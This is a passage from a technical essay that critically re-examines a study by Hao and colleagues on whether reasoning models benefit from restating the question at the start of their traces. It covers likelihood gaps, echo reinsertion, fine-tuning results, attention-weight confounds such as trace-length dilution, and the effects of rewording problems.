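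With one trace per question, the two groups contain entirely different questions, so a mild link between echoing and difficulty would be enough to produce the result. Suppose that half the questions are easy and half are hard, and that the model gets 85% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right whether or not it echoes. If it echoes on 80% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones, its accuracy will be 64% with an echo and 58% without, which is close to the observed gap even though echoing has no effect in this example.

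Hao and colleagues define a better comparison but don't carry it out. They describe a hypothetical echo-free model τ, which is the real model π restricted to traces without an echo:

τ(y | x) = π(y | x) / Zₓ if trace y has no echo, and 0 otherwise

Here Zₓ is the probability that the model answers question x without echoing. According to the paper, nobody can calculate Zₓ exactly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible echo-free traces. But an experimenter can sample from τ without knowing Zₓ, by letting the model answer the same question repeatedly and discarding every trace that echoes. Since three quarters of traces contain echoes, this takes about four attempts per echo-free trace on a typical question, and many more on questions where the model nearly always echoes. The kept and discarded traces would then answer the same questions, and the model would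 have written all of them itself.

Hao and colleagues instead deleted the openings of existing traces and measured what this did to their probability.

### The Echo Likelihood Gap

For a trace y, they first calculate the average log-probability that the model gives each token:

L(y) = (1/|y|) Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The unit is the nat. An average of −0.1 nats means that the model gave a typical token a probability of about 90%. The Echo Likelihood Gap is the difference between the original trace and the same trace without its opening:

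ΔL = L(original) − L(trimmed)

A positive gap means that the model finds the original more probable, token for token. If the trace consists of an opening e followed by reasoning s, the suffix-only gap compares the model's predictions of the reasoning alone:

ΔL_suffix = L(s | x, e) − L(s | x)

Take a trace of 100 tokens in which the echo fills 30. The echo tokens average −0.1 nats, and the reasoning tokens average −0.4 with the echo in front of them and −0.5 without it. The original trace then averages −0.31 and the trimmed one −0.5, so ΔL is 0.19. The suffix-only gap is 0.1. The other 0.09 has nothing to do with the echo's influence on the reasoning. It arises because the echo's own words are easier to predict than the reasoning, so including them raises the average. In general,

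ΔL = ΔL_suffix + a × [L(e | x) − L(s | x, e)]

where a is the share of the trace that the opening takes up. The table gives the results for the distilled Llama model, with the last row calculated from the two gaps.

| Nats per token | Correct traces (819) | Wrong traces (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Echo Likelihood Gap | 2.523 | 2.442 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.779 | 0.766 |
| Suffix-only gap | 1.145 | 1.294 |
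| Remainder | 1.378 | 1.148 |

Hao and colleagues treat the first row as their central finding and write that a larger gap "strongly correlates with correct final answers". The average gap is 0.081 nats larger for correct traces than for wrong ones, about a tenth of a standard deviation. If we drew one correct and one wrong trace at random, the correct one would have the larger gap only about 53% of the time. A simple test on the published averages gives p ≈ 0.07.

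The suffix-only gap comes closer to measuring how the opening affects the reasoning, but it is larger for wrong traces. Hao and colleagues suggest that an echo can act like confirmation bias, making flawed reasoning seem more plausible to the model. If they are right, the measure doesn't distinguish an echo that helps from one that misleads.

The advantage of correct traces therefore comes entirely from the remainder, which depends partly on a, the share of the trace that was cut. The researchers cut about 219 tokens from traces in both groups, which is a larger share of a short trace than of a long one. If the model's correct traces were shorter, perhaps because easy questions take fewer steps, they would tend to have larger gaps even if the echo never helped.

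In the version they submitted to ICLR, Hao and colleagues also used a logistic regression to predict whether an answer was right. Each extra nat of gap multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.27 (p = 0.022). They say the regression controls for the length of the trace, but the variable they included is the length of the removed opening, which hardly varies. The coefficients also imply a 72% chance of a right answer for a trace with an average gap and a removed opening of average length, whereas the model was right 62% of the time. A regression of this kind should match the overall rate, so either the table contains an error or the researchers rescaled the variables.

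### Why any missing opening produces a gap

Nearly every trace had a positive gap, but so would almost any text with its beginning removed. Cutting 219 tokens from the robe trace would make it start in the middle of the sentence that halves 2 to get 1. To score the rest, the model would have to predict those words immediately after the question, where hardly any trace would contain them. Later phrases that refer back to the missing part would also become harder to predict. Both effects would occur whether or not the missing part helped the model find the answer.

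An echo also raises the average because copied text is easy to predict. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2026) examines small instruction-following models that sometimes copy the user's prompt into their answers. Forcing an answer to begin with two tokens of the prompt made the models copy it significantly more often. With five forced tokens, Gemma 3n E4B echoed almost 40% of the time, on prompts chosen because the models had not echoed them unforced. The researchers then disabled induction heads, which they suspected of doing the copying. These attention heads detect an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict whatever followed it. Disabling them reduced echoing more than disabling randomly chosen heads did. These aren't reasoning models, and their echoes are a fault rather than a way of starting to reason. But if the same mechanism operates in reasoning models, the first few words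 of an echo will make the rest highly probable, whether or not the echo serves a purpose.

Hao and colleagues' data include something close to a control, because the researchers must have cut the openings of traces without a detected echo as well. They write that the gap for these traces is zero by definition, since there is nothing to remove, but the published standard deviation rules this out. Of the 819 correct traces, 191 had no detected echo. If all of those had a gap of zero, the other 628 would have to average 3.29 nats for the overall mean to be 2.523. The standard deviation would then be at least 1.39, but the published figure is 0.779. The nearly constant length of the cuts had already suggested that echo-free traces were cut too.

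Only one of the 1,319 traces had a negative gap, so the traces without an echo evidently also became less probable when they lost their openings, and the gap measures the effect of removing any opening. Hao and colleagues could still compare the average gap in the 985 traces with an echo and the 334 without one. If the gap was much larger in the traces with an echo, for cuts that removed the same share of the trace, that would be better evidence that echoes have an effect of their own, though still only on probability.

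To check whether length explained the gap, they grouped traces by the number of tokens they had removed. The gap was positive in every group, but the highest group covers all cuts of 21 tokens or more, which includes nearly every trace.

They also derive a formula linking the gap to correctness. If correct and wrong traces cover the same questions and are similar in length, the formula implies that correct traces with larger gaps should be less probable than wrong ones under the echo-free model. But no question appears in both groups here. Even if the conditions held, the formula would not show that echoing makes an answer more likely to be right, because it relates one probability to another and uses correctness only to sort the traces.

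### Sending failed traces back to the question

Hao and colleagues ran a more direct experiment on GSM8K traces that ended in a wrong answer. They took a version of each trace without an echo, cut it at half its length and had the model complete it twice, once directly from the cut and once after adding the words "now I need to look back at the question again:". They kept the random seed and all other settings the same.

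| Model | Right after continuing directly | Right after the cue | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15.85% | 26.22% | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.34% | 29.27% | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 10.56% | 10.56% | 0 |

The percentages for the two reasoning models are consistent with 164 traces each. If so, the cue produced 17 more right answers for the distilled Llama model and 13 more for Qwen3-8B. If we treat each model's two runs as independent samples, the first difference is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02), but the second could be (p ≈ 0.1). A paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires the number of traces that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

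Hao and colleagues call the procedure echo reinsertion, although the inserted words don't restate anything. The words end in a colon, which prompts the model to copy the question. Hao and colleagues observed that continuations after the cue returned to the original quantities and constraints, but they don't report how many did. Because the other run had no cue, the gain could come from rereading the question or just from the suggestion that something needs another look. A similar cue accounted for much of ChatGPT's gain in Xu and colleagues' tests.

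Wrong traces can also recover without any return to the question. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), researchers kept only the first 75%, 50% or 25% of a reasoning trace and added a cue such as "Wait, I have enough information to get the final answer." Although this cue tells the model to stop thinking rather than reread the question, some wrong answers became right, and the number rose as the researchers kept less of the trace. They compared these answers with those from complete traces, so part of the benefit must come from cutting the trace, which Hao and colleagues did in both runs.

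*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports gains about as large as Hao and colleagues' from just deleting a failed line of reasoning. The researchers removed one from each of 80 wrong DeepSeek-R1 traces and 160 wrong gpt-oss-120B traces on problems from the HARP benchmark, then had the models continue each trace eight times. Accuracy rose by roughly 8–14%, and replacing the failed part with a short summary helped less than removing it. They conclude that failed attempts bias later reasoning. A cue to look back might help mainly by getting the model to drop a bad approach, in which case "let me try another method" could work as well.

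It would also help to know how often the models succeed on these questions when they start over, because a model that failed a question once will often get it right on another attempt. If starting over also succeeded in 26% of cases, looking back at the question would be no better.

Hao and colleagues attribute the base model's result to a lack of the instruction-following and reasoning habits that later training provides. If so, the benefit depends on a learned response to the cue. But the argument about causal attention applies equally to base models, and a second copy of the question did help the base model Llama-2-70B, so Qwen3-8B-Base may not have copied the question after the colon. Inserting a second copy of the question directly would settle this.

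All the traces in this experiment had already failed, so the cue could not turn a right answer into a wrong one. A user doesn't know in advance which traces are wrong and would have to apply the cue to all of them. The distilled Llama model had 500 wrong traces and 819 right ones. An increase of 10.4 points on the wrong ones would give about 52 more right answers. If the cue also made 52 of the 819 right answers wrong, or about 6%, the overall gain would be zero. For Qwen3-8B, which already gets about 87% of GSM8K questions right, losing only about 1% of its right answers would cancel the gain.

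Some of the 164 starting traces may also have had an echo that the researchers removed before the experiment, because only 143 of the distilled Llama model's 500 wrong traces had no detected echo. The run without the cue would then continue from text that the model wouldn't have written, which could lower its accuracy and make the cue look more helpful.

Echoic Prompting, another method from the same study, does insert the question. After the model writes an initial chain of reasoning, the method adds a reminder to look back at the question, then the full question, and the model continues. Hao and colleagues compared this with a method by Chen Qian and colleagues that inserts words such as "So" and "Hmm" to prompt more thinking. They used the distilled Llama model, with token limits of up to 12,288 on the AIME 2024 competition and 5,120 on MATH-500, and report that Echoic Prompting did consistently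 and substantially better.

The researchers present the scores only as curves on a plot. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so a 10-point lead there would amount to three problems. Decoding was also deterministic, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary between samples. MATH-500 provides firmer evidence because it has 500 problems, but the result still shows only that a reminder plus the question works better than "Hmm". Testing the question's contribution would require comparing that combination with the reminder alone.

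Both methods return the model to the question after it has done some work, so they provide evidence about re-reading, not about copying the question at the start. Re-reading could help a model even if that initial copying does not.

### Training models to echo

The fine-tuning experiment does test the opening. Hao and colleagues had gpt-oss-120B solve about 7,000 GSM8K training questions and kept only solutions with the right answer. From these they made one training set in which every solution opens with an echo and another in which none does. They call training on the first set Echo-Distilled SFT (supervised fine-tuning). They trained each of three models both ways, with the same number of steps and the same settings.

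All scores in the table are percentages. Under strict scoring, an answer counts only if it is in a prescribed format, while flexible scoring allows more variation in where the number appears. MathQA is a multiple-choice test, and Hendrycks-MATH is another name for the MATH collection.

| Model and training | GSM8K, strict | GSM8K, flexible | MathQA | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, no fine-tuning | 79.4 | 80.5 | 31.0 | 0.76 |
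| with echoes | 94.2 | 94.2 | 58.8 | 10.0 |
| without echoes | 90.8 | 90.8 | 47.0 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, no fine-tuning | 87.49 | 88.1 | 49.2 | 0.8 |
| with echoes | 93.1 | 93.4 | 53.7 | 6.1 |
| without echoes | 90.3 | 90.1 | 51.8 | 5.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, no fine-tuning | 67.6 | 66.1 | 31.6 | 0.38 |
| with echoes | 78.2 | 79.7 | 34.8 | 3.0 |
| without echoes | 80.5 | 79.5 | 31.4 | 0.76 |

Both Qwen models scored higher on GSM8K after training with echoes than after training without them, by 3.4 and 2.8 points under strict scoring. For Qwen3-8B-Base, that is about 45 more correct answers out of 1,319, too many to attribute to the choice of questions. Flexible scoring gives almost the same differences, so answer format probably doesn't explain them. But two training runs on identical data can produce models of different quality, and the table gives only one score for each condition. Training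 on solutions without echoes improved Qwen3-8B-Base by 11.4 points, more than adding echoes did.

The distilled Llama model is the most informative because its spontaneous echoes are the ones Hao and colleagues studied in detail. It had opened about three quarters of its traces with an echo, and training on solutions without echoes should have suppressed this. Under strict scoring, the version trained without echoes did 2.3 points better than the version trained with them (80.5% against 78.2%). Under flexible scoring it did 0.2 points worse, or about three questions. If the echo were important to how this model solves school arithmetic, we would expect the version trained without echoes to do clearly worse. Hao and colleagues describe the improvements on this model as consistent, but the gains they cite are from the other two benchmarks.

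The Hendrycks-MATH scores are too low to measure mathematical ability. The distilled Llama model scores 0.38% before fine-tuning, yet in the plots for Echoic Prompting the same model gets around 60–70% on MATH-500, a subset of the same problems. The scoring program was probably rejecting right answers because of their format, in which case a small change in format could look like a large change in ability. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 1.8% without echoes and about 10% with them. A model that solves 60% of the problems would get the same two scores, without solving any more problems, if the share of its answers in an acceptable format rose from 3% to 17%.

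The largest gain was on MathQA, where Qwen3-8B-Base improved by 11.8 points and the other models improved by less. Echoing may not explain these gains, depending on how the test was scored. Multiple-choice questions are often scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, without having it write anything first. If Hao and colleagues did this, the models never echoed on MathQA, and the improvement must have come from something else they learned in training.

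### More than one difference between the training sets

Hao and colleagues say the two sets differ mainly in the initial echo, a short opening that the editing model "minimally" inserts where one is missing. But their prompt also instructed the editing model to think out loud and to repeat the question or key parts of it "multiple times throughout your reasoning process", for example to confirm details or after a few steps of calculation. This partly conflicts with another instruction in the prompt, to keep the original reasoning. Where the editing model followed the request for repetition, training on its solutions teaches re-reading as well as echoing.

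The average difference in length, 39 tokens, suggests that most solutions gained little extra repetition, though a minority may have gained much more. The researchers used the insertion prompt only on solutions without an echo, and their detector found echoes in 86% of traces from gpt-oss on GSM8K. If the training solutions were similar, the researchers edited only about one in seven to make the set with echoes.

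For the set without echoes, they would have had to edit the other six in seven solutions. They prompted the model to rewrite the reasoning without the opening repetition and keep everything else the same. A program discarded solutions whose final answer had changed, but it couldn't detect a missing condition or a break in the explanation. An opening such as "the white fiber is half of 2 bolts" both restates and interprets the problem, and the editing model might remove the interpretation along with the restatement. Any such damage would make the solutions without echoes worse training material, so the set with echoes would look better by comparison.

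The two editing prompts also differ in their instructions for the final answer. The insertion prompt specifies a concise plain value after the reasoning, while the removal prompt requires only that the answer stay the same. This may have made answer formats slightly more uniform in the set with echoes, which would matter most on a benchmark where an answer's format determines whether it is marked correct.

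A cleaner comparison would control for length and include the unedited solutions as another training set. It would also report how often each fine-tuned model echoes the test questions, to show whether the higher scores came with more echoing.

The solutions in both sets are also very short. Two of the three models had learned to write long traces, and after this training they probably wrote much shorter ones on GSM8K. An echo that makes up more than a fifth of a solution could matter for reasons that don't apply to a trace of 10,000 tokens, where the model can return to the question many times. The gains for the Qwen models are therefore evidence that an opening echo can help when a model writes only a few lines of working.

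## Do later reasoning steps draw on the restatement?

Training a model to echo could improve its answers even if its later reasoning never uses the echo. Hao and colleagues argue that the later reasoning does use it, and that an echo refocuses the model's attention on the problem and keeps a long trace from drifting. Their main evidence is that correct traces attend more to their openings than wrong traces do, but this difference is just as large in traces that don't open with an echo. Experiments that remove text or block attention give better evidence of what a model relies on, but none has yet isolated the echo.

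### What an attention weight measures

When a model processes token i, each of its attention heads gives a score sᵢⱼ to every token j up to and including i. The head turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Each token j also supplies a vector computed from its internal state. The head adds these vectors together in proportion to their attention weights, and the result becomes part of token i's state.

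A token can receive a large attention weight without affecting the answer, because its vector may be close to zero or later layers may not use it. The weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve often puts most of its weight on a few uninformative tokens, called attention sinks. A token with a small weight may still matter, since the same information may arrive through other tokens. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) explains that FlowTracer, a training method built on attention, filters the weights before using them because raw attention mixes useful structure with noise.

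Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, measured attention in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images, and its effect on the answers. When the question followed the image, the position from which the model predicts its answer gave the image up to 9.4% of its attention. Yet in a separate test on 250 yes/no pairs, blocking that position's attention to the image in every layer didn't change accuracy. Blocking its attention to the question instead lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Blocking its attention to a random stretch of text of the same size lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which could be chance.

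The model presumably still used the image, because the question's tokens came after it and could pass its content on. A reasoning trace has many more routes like this. So blocking the link between an answer and an echo could have no effect even if the steps in between depended on the echo.

### Correct traces attend more to their openings

Hao and colleagues measured the average attention from the tokens in each GSM8K trace by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to the trace's opening and to the question. In layers 7–18 of the model's 32, the opening received 14.45% in correct traces and 11.58% in wrong ones, a difference of 2.87 points. The question received 12.17% and 11.51%, a difference of 0.66 points. They conclude that the echo serves as a "working memory anchor" and that its effect is concentrated in these middle layers.

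The layers are fairly similar. The gap is 3.28 points in the last layer, larger than the 2.87 in the middle. Relative to how much traces vary, it is almost the same in the early, middle and late layers, at 0.82, 0.83 and 0.83 standard deviations.

The bigger problem appears when we separate traces by whether the detector found an echo. These are the figures for the last layer.

| Attention to the opening | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Gap in points |
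|---|---|---|---|
| Echo detected | 13.74% | 10.46% | 3.28 |
| No echo detected | 13.28% | 9.87% | 3.41 |

The attention gap between correct and incorrect traces is slightly larger when there is no echo, though it should shrink if the echo produced it. Whether a trace has an echo makes a difference of only about half a point. The detector misses some echoes, and given its error rates, perhaps 100 of the 334 traces in the second row had one, but that is too few to explain why the gap doesn't shrink.

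Fine-tuning gives a similar result. In layers 7–18, the gap between correct and wrong traces was 1.90 points before fine-tuning, 2.40 after training on solutions without echoes, and 3.20 after training on solutions with echoes. The echo may have contributed to the larger increase, but the gap can evidently grow even as a model learns not to echo.

Correct traces may have more orderly attention in general. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) reports that in correct solutions, attention from the answer tokens moves forward along the trace and stays on a few key points, while in wrong ones it is diffuse and irregular. A model that is solving a problem correctly might attend steadily to whatever it wrote first, whether a copy of the question or the first line of a calculation.

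Hao and colleagues also examined a few traces in detail. In a correct solution to a problem about a woman who sells duck eggs, attention to the echo fell mainly on tokens such as "16", "eggs" and "3". When they traced attention backwards from an answer token, the paths repeatedly passed through the echo in correct traces, but more often ended in the question in wrong ones. We would expect this if the model took its facts from the echo, but Hao and colleagues illustrate these paths with only three examples.

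### How a longer trace dilutes attention

Wrong traces are often longer than correct ones, and length alone lowers attention to the opening. Suppose a question has 100 tokens, the opening of the trace has 32, and every token attends equally to itself and all the tokens before it. The 100th token of the trace attends to 200 tokens, so the opening gets 32/200, or 16%, of its attention. That share falls to 8% at the 300th token and 5.3% at the 500th.

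A longer trace has more of these late tokens, so its average is lower. The average is 11.7% over a trace of 400 tokens and 9.6% over one of 600. This 2.1-point gap is about as large as the one Hao and colleagues found across all layers (10.64% against 8.49%), even though the model in the example treats the opening like any other text.

Their average also includes the opening's own tokens, which have little else in the trace to attend to. If those 32 tokens gave half their attention to the opening, they would add 4 percentage points to the average for a 400-token trace but only 2.7 for a 600-token trace.

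Hao and colleagues didn't control for trace length in this analysis or report how long the correct and wrong traces were. When they fixed the length of the opening at 32, 64 or 128 tokens, the gap stayed positive, at 2.19, 2.83 and 1.08 points, but dilution would also produce a positive gap at each length. Subtracting the published figures from one another gives the attention to each part of the opening.

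| Part of the trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–32 | 10.61% | 8.42% |
| Tokens 33–64 | 6.17% | 5.52% |
| Tokens 65–128 | 3.73% | 5.49% |

Most of the gap comes from the first 32 tokens. In the robe trace, these would include the words "Okay, so I've got this math problem here" and only part of the copy. Wrong traces gave more attention than correct ones to tokens 65–128, where a copy of a longer question would often continue. Dilution can't explain this reversal, and the refocusing account doesn't easily explain it either. Perhaps the questions the model got wrong were longer, so it was still copying them in this range, while on the others it had begun calculating.

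The first row also nearly matches the averages from the main analysis, for which Hao and colleagues say they used the detector's estimate of each echo's length. In their other tests, they removed an average of 219 tokens. But attention to the first 219 tokens can't be lower than attention to the first 128, so the main analysis must have covered openings of around 32 tokens, unless they calculated the two sets of figures differently.

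Attention to the question suggests that dilution isn't the whole explanation. In the example, it falls by about a fifth, from 40% to 32%, and attention to the opening falls by nearly as much. In the actual traces, attention to the question was only about 5% lower when the answer was wrong, while attention to the opening was 20% lower. Hao and colleagues call the question a negative control for this reason.

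Comparing correct and wrong traces would be a good control if both returned to the question equally often, but wrong traces may return to it more. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined attention while a model counted the letters in words. Attention to the question rose to more than four times its usual level at moments of reflection, such as when the model wrote "Wait". If wrong traces contain more reflection, these increases could offset the dilution of attention to the question.

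Dang and colleagues corrected for dilution by dividing each attention weight by 1/p, the weight each token would get if the token at position p spread its attention evenly. Every token in the example above would then score 1, whatever the length of the trace. They also left out the first three tokens, which often act as attention sinks. Hao and colleagues' formula includes neither correction.

Distance can also lower the scores that an attention head turns into weights. In *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured these scores because the weights shrink "mechanically" as a text grows. They inserted blank lines between an important conclusion in a trace and the final answer, increasing the distance by 40%. The answer's scores for the conclusion fell by 19.2% in the last layer of Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in that of Gemma-4-31B. So a long trace can reduce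 attention to its opening through lower scores as well as through more text competing for it.

In one test, Hao and colleagues avoid the problem of trace length by comparing only the first 32 positions of each trace. Correct traces attended significantly more to the opening at 10 of these positions, and wrong traces attended significantly more to the question at 22. Hao and colleagues conclude that successful reasoning shifts attention from the question to the echo. But the model is usually still writing the echo at these positions, so the test can't show how later steps use it. Longer questions could also produce this pattern, since they have more tokens to attend to.

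*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (2026) compares correct and wrong traces for the same prompts, which controls for differences between questions. It maps how strongly each reasoning step depends on earlier text. In the shallow layers, correct traces keep a visible link to the question and to several earlier steps, while wrong traces depend mostly on what the model has just written. Hao and colleagues' data partly agree. In their early layers, attention to the question differs between correct and wrong traces by 0.48 standard deviations, compared with 0.18 in the late layers. Correct reasoning may therefore stay connected to the original question as well as to the model's restatement of it.

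### Sentences that change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues used three methods to find the sentences that matter most in a trace. They studied 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, averaging 144 sentences each, with one correct and one wrong trace for each of ten MATH problems. They used GPT-4o to label each sentence by its function.

Resampling single sentences affected the final answer most when the sentence set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, and less when it calculated something or recalled a fact. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Five digits at four bits each would give 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits, so the answer is 19. The model was heading for 20 until it wrote a sentence proposing to convert the number to decimal. That sentence had the largest effect in the trace.

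Ranking sentences by attention gives a similar result. Some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, focus from many later positions on the same few sentences, which are mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered its accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% when the researchers chose receiver heads, and to 37.3% when they mostly chose other heads from the same layers. Receiver heads therefore seem to matter more than others. But the attention they gave a sentence correlated only weakly with its effect on later sentences under resampling (average rank correlation 0.22).

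The third method blocks attention to one sentence at a time. In the base-16 trace, Bogdan and colleagues highlight links from the first doubt about 20 to the later discovery of a discrepancy, and from the decimal value to the sentences that check it. None of the highlighted links starts at the opening sentence, which restates the problem.

The main resampling results leave out "problem setup", the label that includes rephrasing, because it is rare, covering only 2.4% of sentences, or three or four per trace. An appendix describes its effect on the final answer as "moderate-high", which is some evidence that restatements matter. But when the model replaced such a sentence, it tended to write another with much the same meaning, leaving few real alternatives to compare. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten alternatives. An alternative with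 a different meaning may also start solving the problem in a particular way, so any effect could come from the new sentence rather than from losing the restatement.

The label also misses some restatements. In the base-16 trace, "First, the number given is 66666 in base 16" counts as fact retrieval, a much larger category that includes details of the problem and formulas from memory. Fact retrieval had less effect on answers than planning did, but an average over the whole category is weak evidence about restatement in particular.

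### Removing the original fact

Facts from the input may matter more when the task is to weigh them. In a five-day project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the same methods to legal reasoning by having models judge invented criminal cases with ambiguous evidence. When they resampled sentences from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 18 cases, the influential sentences generally recalled facts rather than expressing plans or doubts. In a smaller model, attention went mainly to recent sentences and correlated only weakly (0.23) with the sentences' influence.

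They then removed sentences from the indictment one at a time and measured how each removal changed R1-Distill-Llama-8B's predictions for each sentence of an existing trace. In one case, a man had 47 grams of cocaine, and the law presumed an intent to sell above 28 grams. Removing a fact like this mainly affected the predictions for sentences that restated it.

The sentences that weighed the evidence may have changed little because the model could take the fact from its restatement, which was still in the trace, or because those sentences didn't depend on the fact. Removing the restatements as well would distinguish these explanations, but the researchers ran out of time. Later restatements also changed, even when an earlier one was available, so the model was still using the indictment, at least for the wording, after restating it.

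Removing a sentence near the start of the trace that restated the 28-gram threshold changed the predictions for a sentence 16 places later, which began with the same words, "The prosecution says". JeaniceK and colleagues caution that such links may reflect copying by induction heads rather than reasoning from the restated fact. Their measure averages over all the words in a sentence, so a change in stock phrases can count as much as a change in the conclusion.

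Dang and colleagues removed the whole question from the input after the trace reached its first answer, leaving R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to continue with only its own reasoning. The model solved 20 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, compared with 19 when the question remained, and 14 AIME 2025 problems, compared with 11. Accuracy also rose from 27.2% to 29.3% on logic problems, but fell by about half a percentage point on letter counting. Much of the improvement on the harder tasks came from traces that had previously got stuck repeating themselves.

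By that stage, a trace usually contains everything the model needs to finish. If the question were removed from the robe problem after R1 had written its first answer, 3, R1 could still reread the problem by copying its echo. But it might also finish using only the calculation, since that answer already incorporates the facts. Removing the question after the echo but before any calculation would show whether the echo is enough to work from, though not whether the model needs it.

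A copy of the question at the end of the trace seems to add little. Lei and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to the correct answers to 60 AIME problems after it read different versions of its reasoning. Repeating the question raised the probability from 0.545 to 0.557 when the model had the full trace and a list of its main conclusions, but lowered it from 0.387 to 0.273 when the model had only the list. The drop, which they don't explain, suggests that the placement of a copy can matter as much as its content.

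### Changing internal states and steering the opening

Researchers have also changed the internal states of reasoning models without changing the text. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that small changes to the states of reasoning tokens could flip the final answers of models distilled from R1. The answers therefore depend on the reasoning, but the paper's attention analysis treats all the reasoning as one segment and doesn't separate restatement from calculation. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that the most influential steps come early or in the middle. On GSM8K, however, influence becomes negligible only after about the fifth of six steps, so "early or in the middle" covers nearly the whole chain and doesn't single out the opening.

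Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal states to change its behaviour, could suppress restatement without editing the trace. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) lists "initialization", in which a model rephrases the task and gives its first thoughts, among the behaviours to target. If a model still solved problems just as well when steered away from rephrasing the task, its restatement would probably be a habit. But the steering would have to leave the first thoughts intact, because they may include a plan.

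The opening of the reasoning may be unusually hard to steer. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, a 2025 report from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, describes attempts to steer the full DeepSeek-R1. In one, the researchers strengthened a pattern associated with division while the model answered "What is 1024 times 2?" Steering failed when they applied it from the first token of the reasoning and worked only if they waited until R1 had written something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

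More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 treats such phrases almost as part of the prompt because they were so common in training. The researchers also found attention sinks towards the end of this opening, whereas in other models they normally find them at the very start of a response. They haven't studied either effect systematically.

If the distilled Llama model has similar attention sinks, much of the attention that Hao and colleagues measured could go to phrases such as "Okay, so" rather than to the facts of the problem. Most of the gap they found comes from the first 32 tokens, where these phrases occur. The trace about duck eggs is evidence against this, because its attention fell on the quantities, but it is a single example. Measuring attention to only the numbers in the copy, across all 1,319 traces, would show whether that trace is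 typical.

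## Does it matter whether the restatement copies the problem or recasts it?

Recasting a problem can raise or lower a model's accuracy, and the change can be far larger than the change from copying it. When the original question remains in the context, as it does in a reasoning trace, an exact copy seems to give most of the benefit of a good recasting.

The largest study of recasting, Zhang and colleagues' *Same Task, Different Statement*, rewrote problems before giving them to the models. It tested eight models on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and code, each in its original wording and in several rewritten versions, all with the same instruction to reason step by step. An unnamed language model wrote the new versions without access to the answers. GPT-4o checked that each one preserved the task, and people checked a sample.

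### Three kinds of rewrite

Decomposition keeps the original problem and adds subgoals without their answers. For the robe problem, the subgoals might be to find the amount of white fiber and then the total.

Concept Reduction removes incidental detail at three levels. The mildest would drop the robe, the next would list the quantities and their relationships, and the most abstract would be close to "b = 2, w = b/2, find b + w". Writing w = b/2 also specifies what "half that much" refers to, which a copy does not.

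Typed Reformulation presents the task as a different kind of reasoning, such as planning or verification. In one coding problem, GPT-4o-mini had to add a tuple to a list. It changed the existing list and failed the test. In the rewritten problem, it had to say what the list should look like afterwards, and it returned a new list and passed. The rewrite probably helped by clarifying which of two reasonable readings the test expected.

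### Why 27.6 points is an upper bound

The eight models averaged 56.0% on the original wording. The average rises to 83.6% if a problem counts as solved when either the original or any rewrite led to a right answer. The study's headline gain of 27.6 points is the difference between these averages, but nobody could obtain it in practice because choosing the successful version requires knowing the answer.

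When a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, extra attempts raise the score even if wording makes no difference. A model with a 40% chance of success on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in six attempts 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran controls on GPT-4o-mini.

| What counts as solving a problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Right on the original wording | 43.7% |
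| Right in at least one of three attempts at the original | 50.3% |
| Right in at least one of six attempts at the original | 54.8% |
| Right on the original or any of five free paraphrases | 60.3% |
| Right on the original or any of a fixed set of structured rewrites | 76.0% |
| The same, with more typed reformulations where available | 80.7% |

Six attempts account for 11 points of the 37-point gain, and free paraphrasing adds 5 or 6 more. The structured rewrites add 16 points over the paraphrases, so their form seems to matter. Free paraphrases on their own did worse than the original.

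But GPT-4o-mini may be a poor model for these controls. Its score on the original wording rose from 43.7% on the first set of problems to 58.5% on a second set, which Zhang and colleagues sampled by the same rule. That is a rise of 14.8 points, while no other model's score rose by more than 7.2. The first score may therefore understate what GPT-4o-mini can do with the original wording, which would exaggerate the benefit of rewriting.

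Decomposition gives a fairer estimate because each problem has only one such rewrite, so there is no choosing among rewrites afterwards. It raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 60.5%. Calculating from the published averages, we find that wrong answers became right on 12.2% of problems and right answers became wrong on 7.7%. GPT-4o-mini gained 19.3 points, while the other seven models gained an average of only 2.4.

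### Which problems benefit

The effects differed greatly between types of problem. The figures below, given where Zhang and colleagues state them, are changes in percentage points averaged over the eight models.

| Type of problem | Most helpful rewrite | Harmful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Search: find items that fit | Decomposition (+8.7) | Typed Reformulation (−24.6) |
| Classification: choose among options | Decomposition (+16.7) | Typed Reformulation (−23.6) |
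| Explanation: account for a fact | Concept Reduction (+33.7) | |
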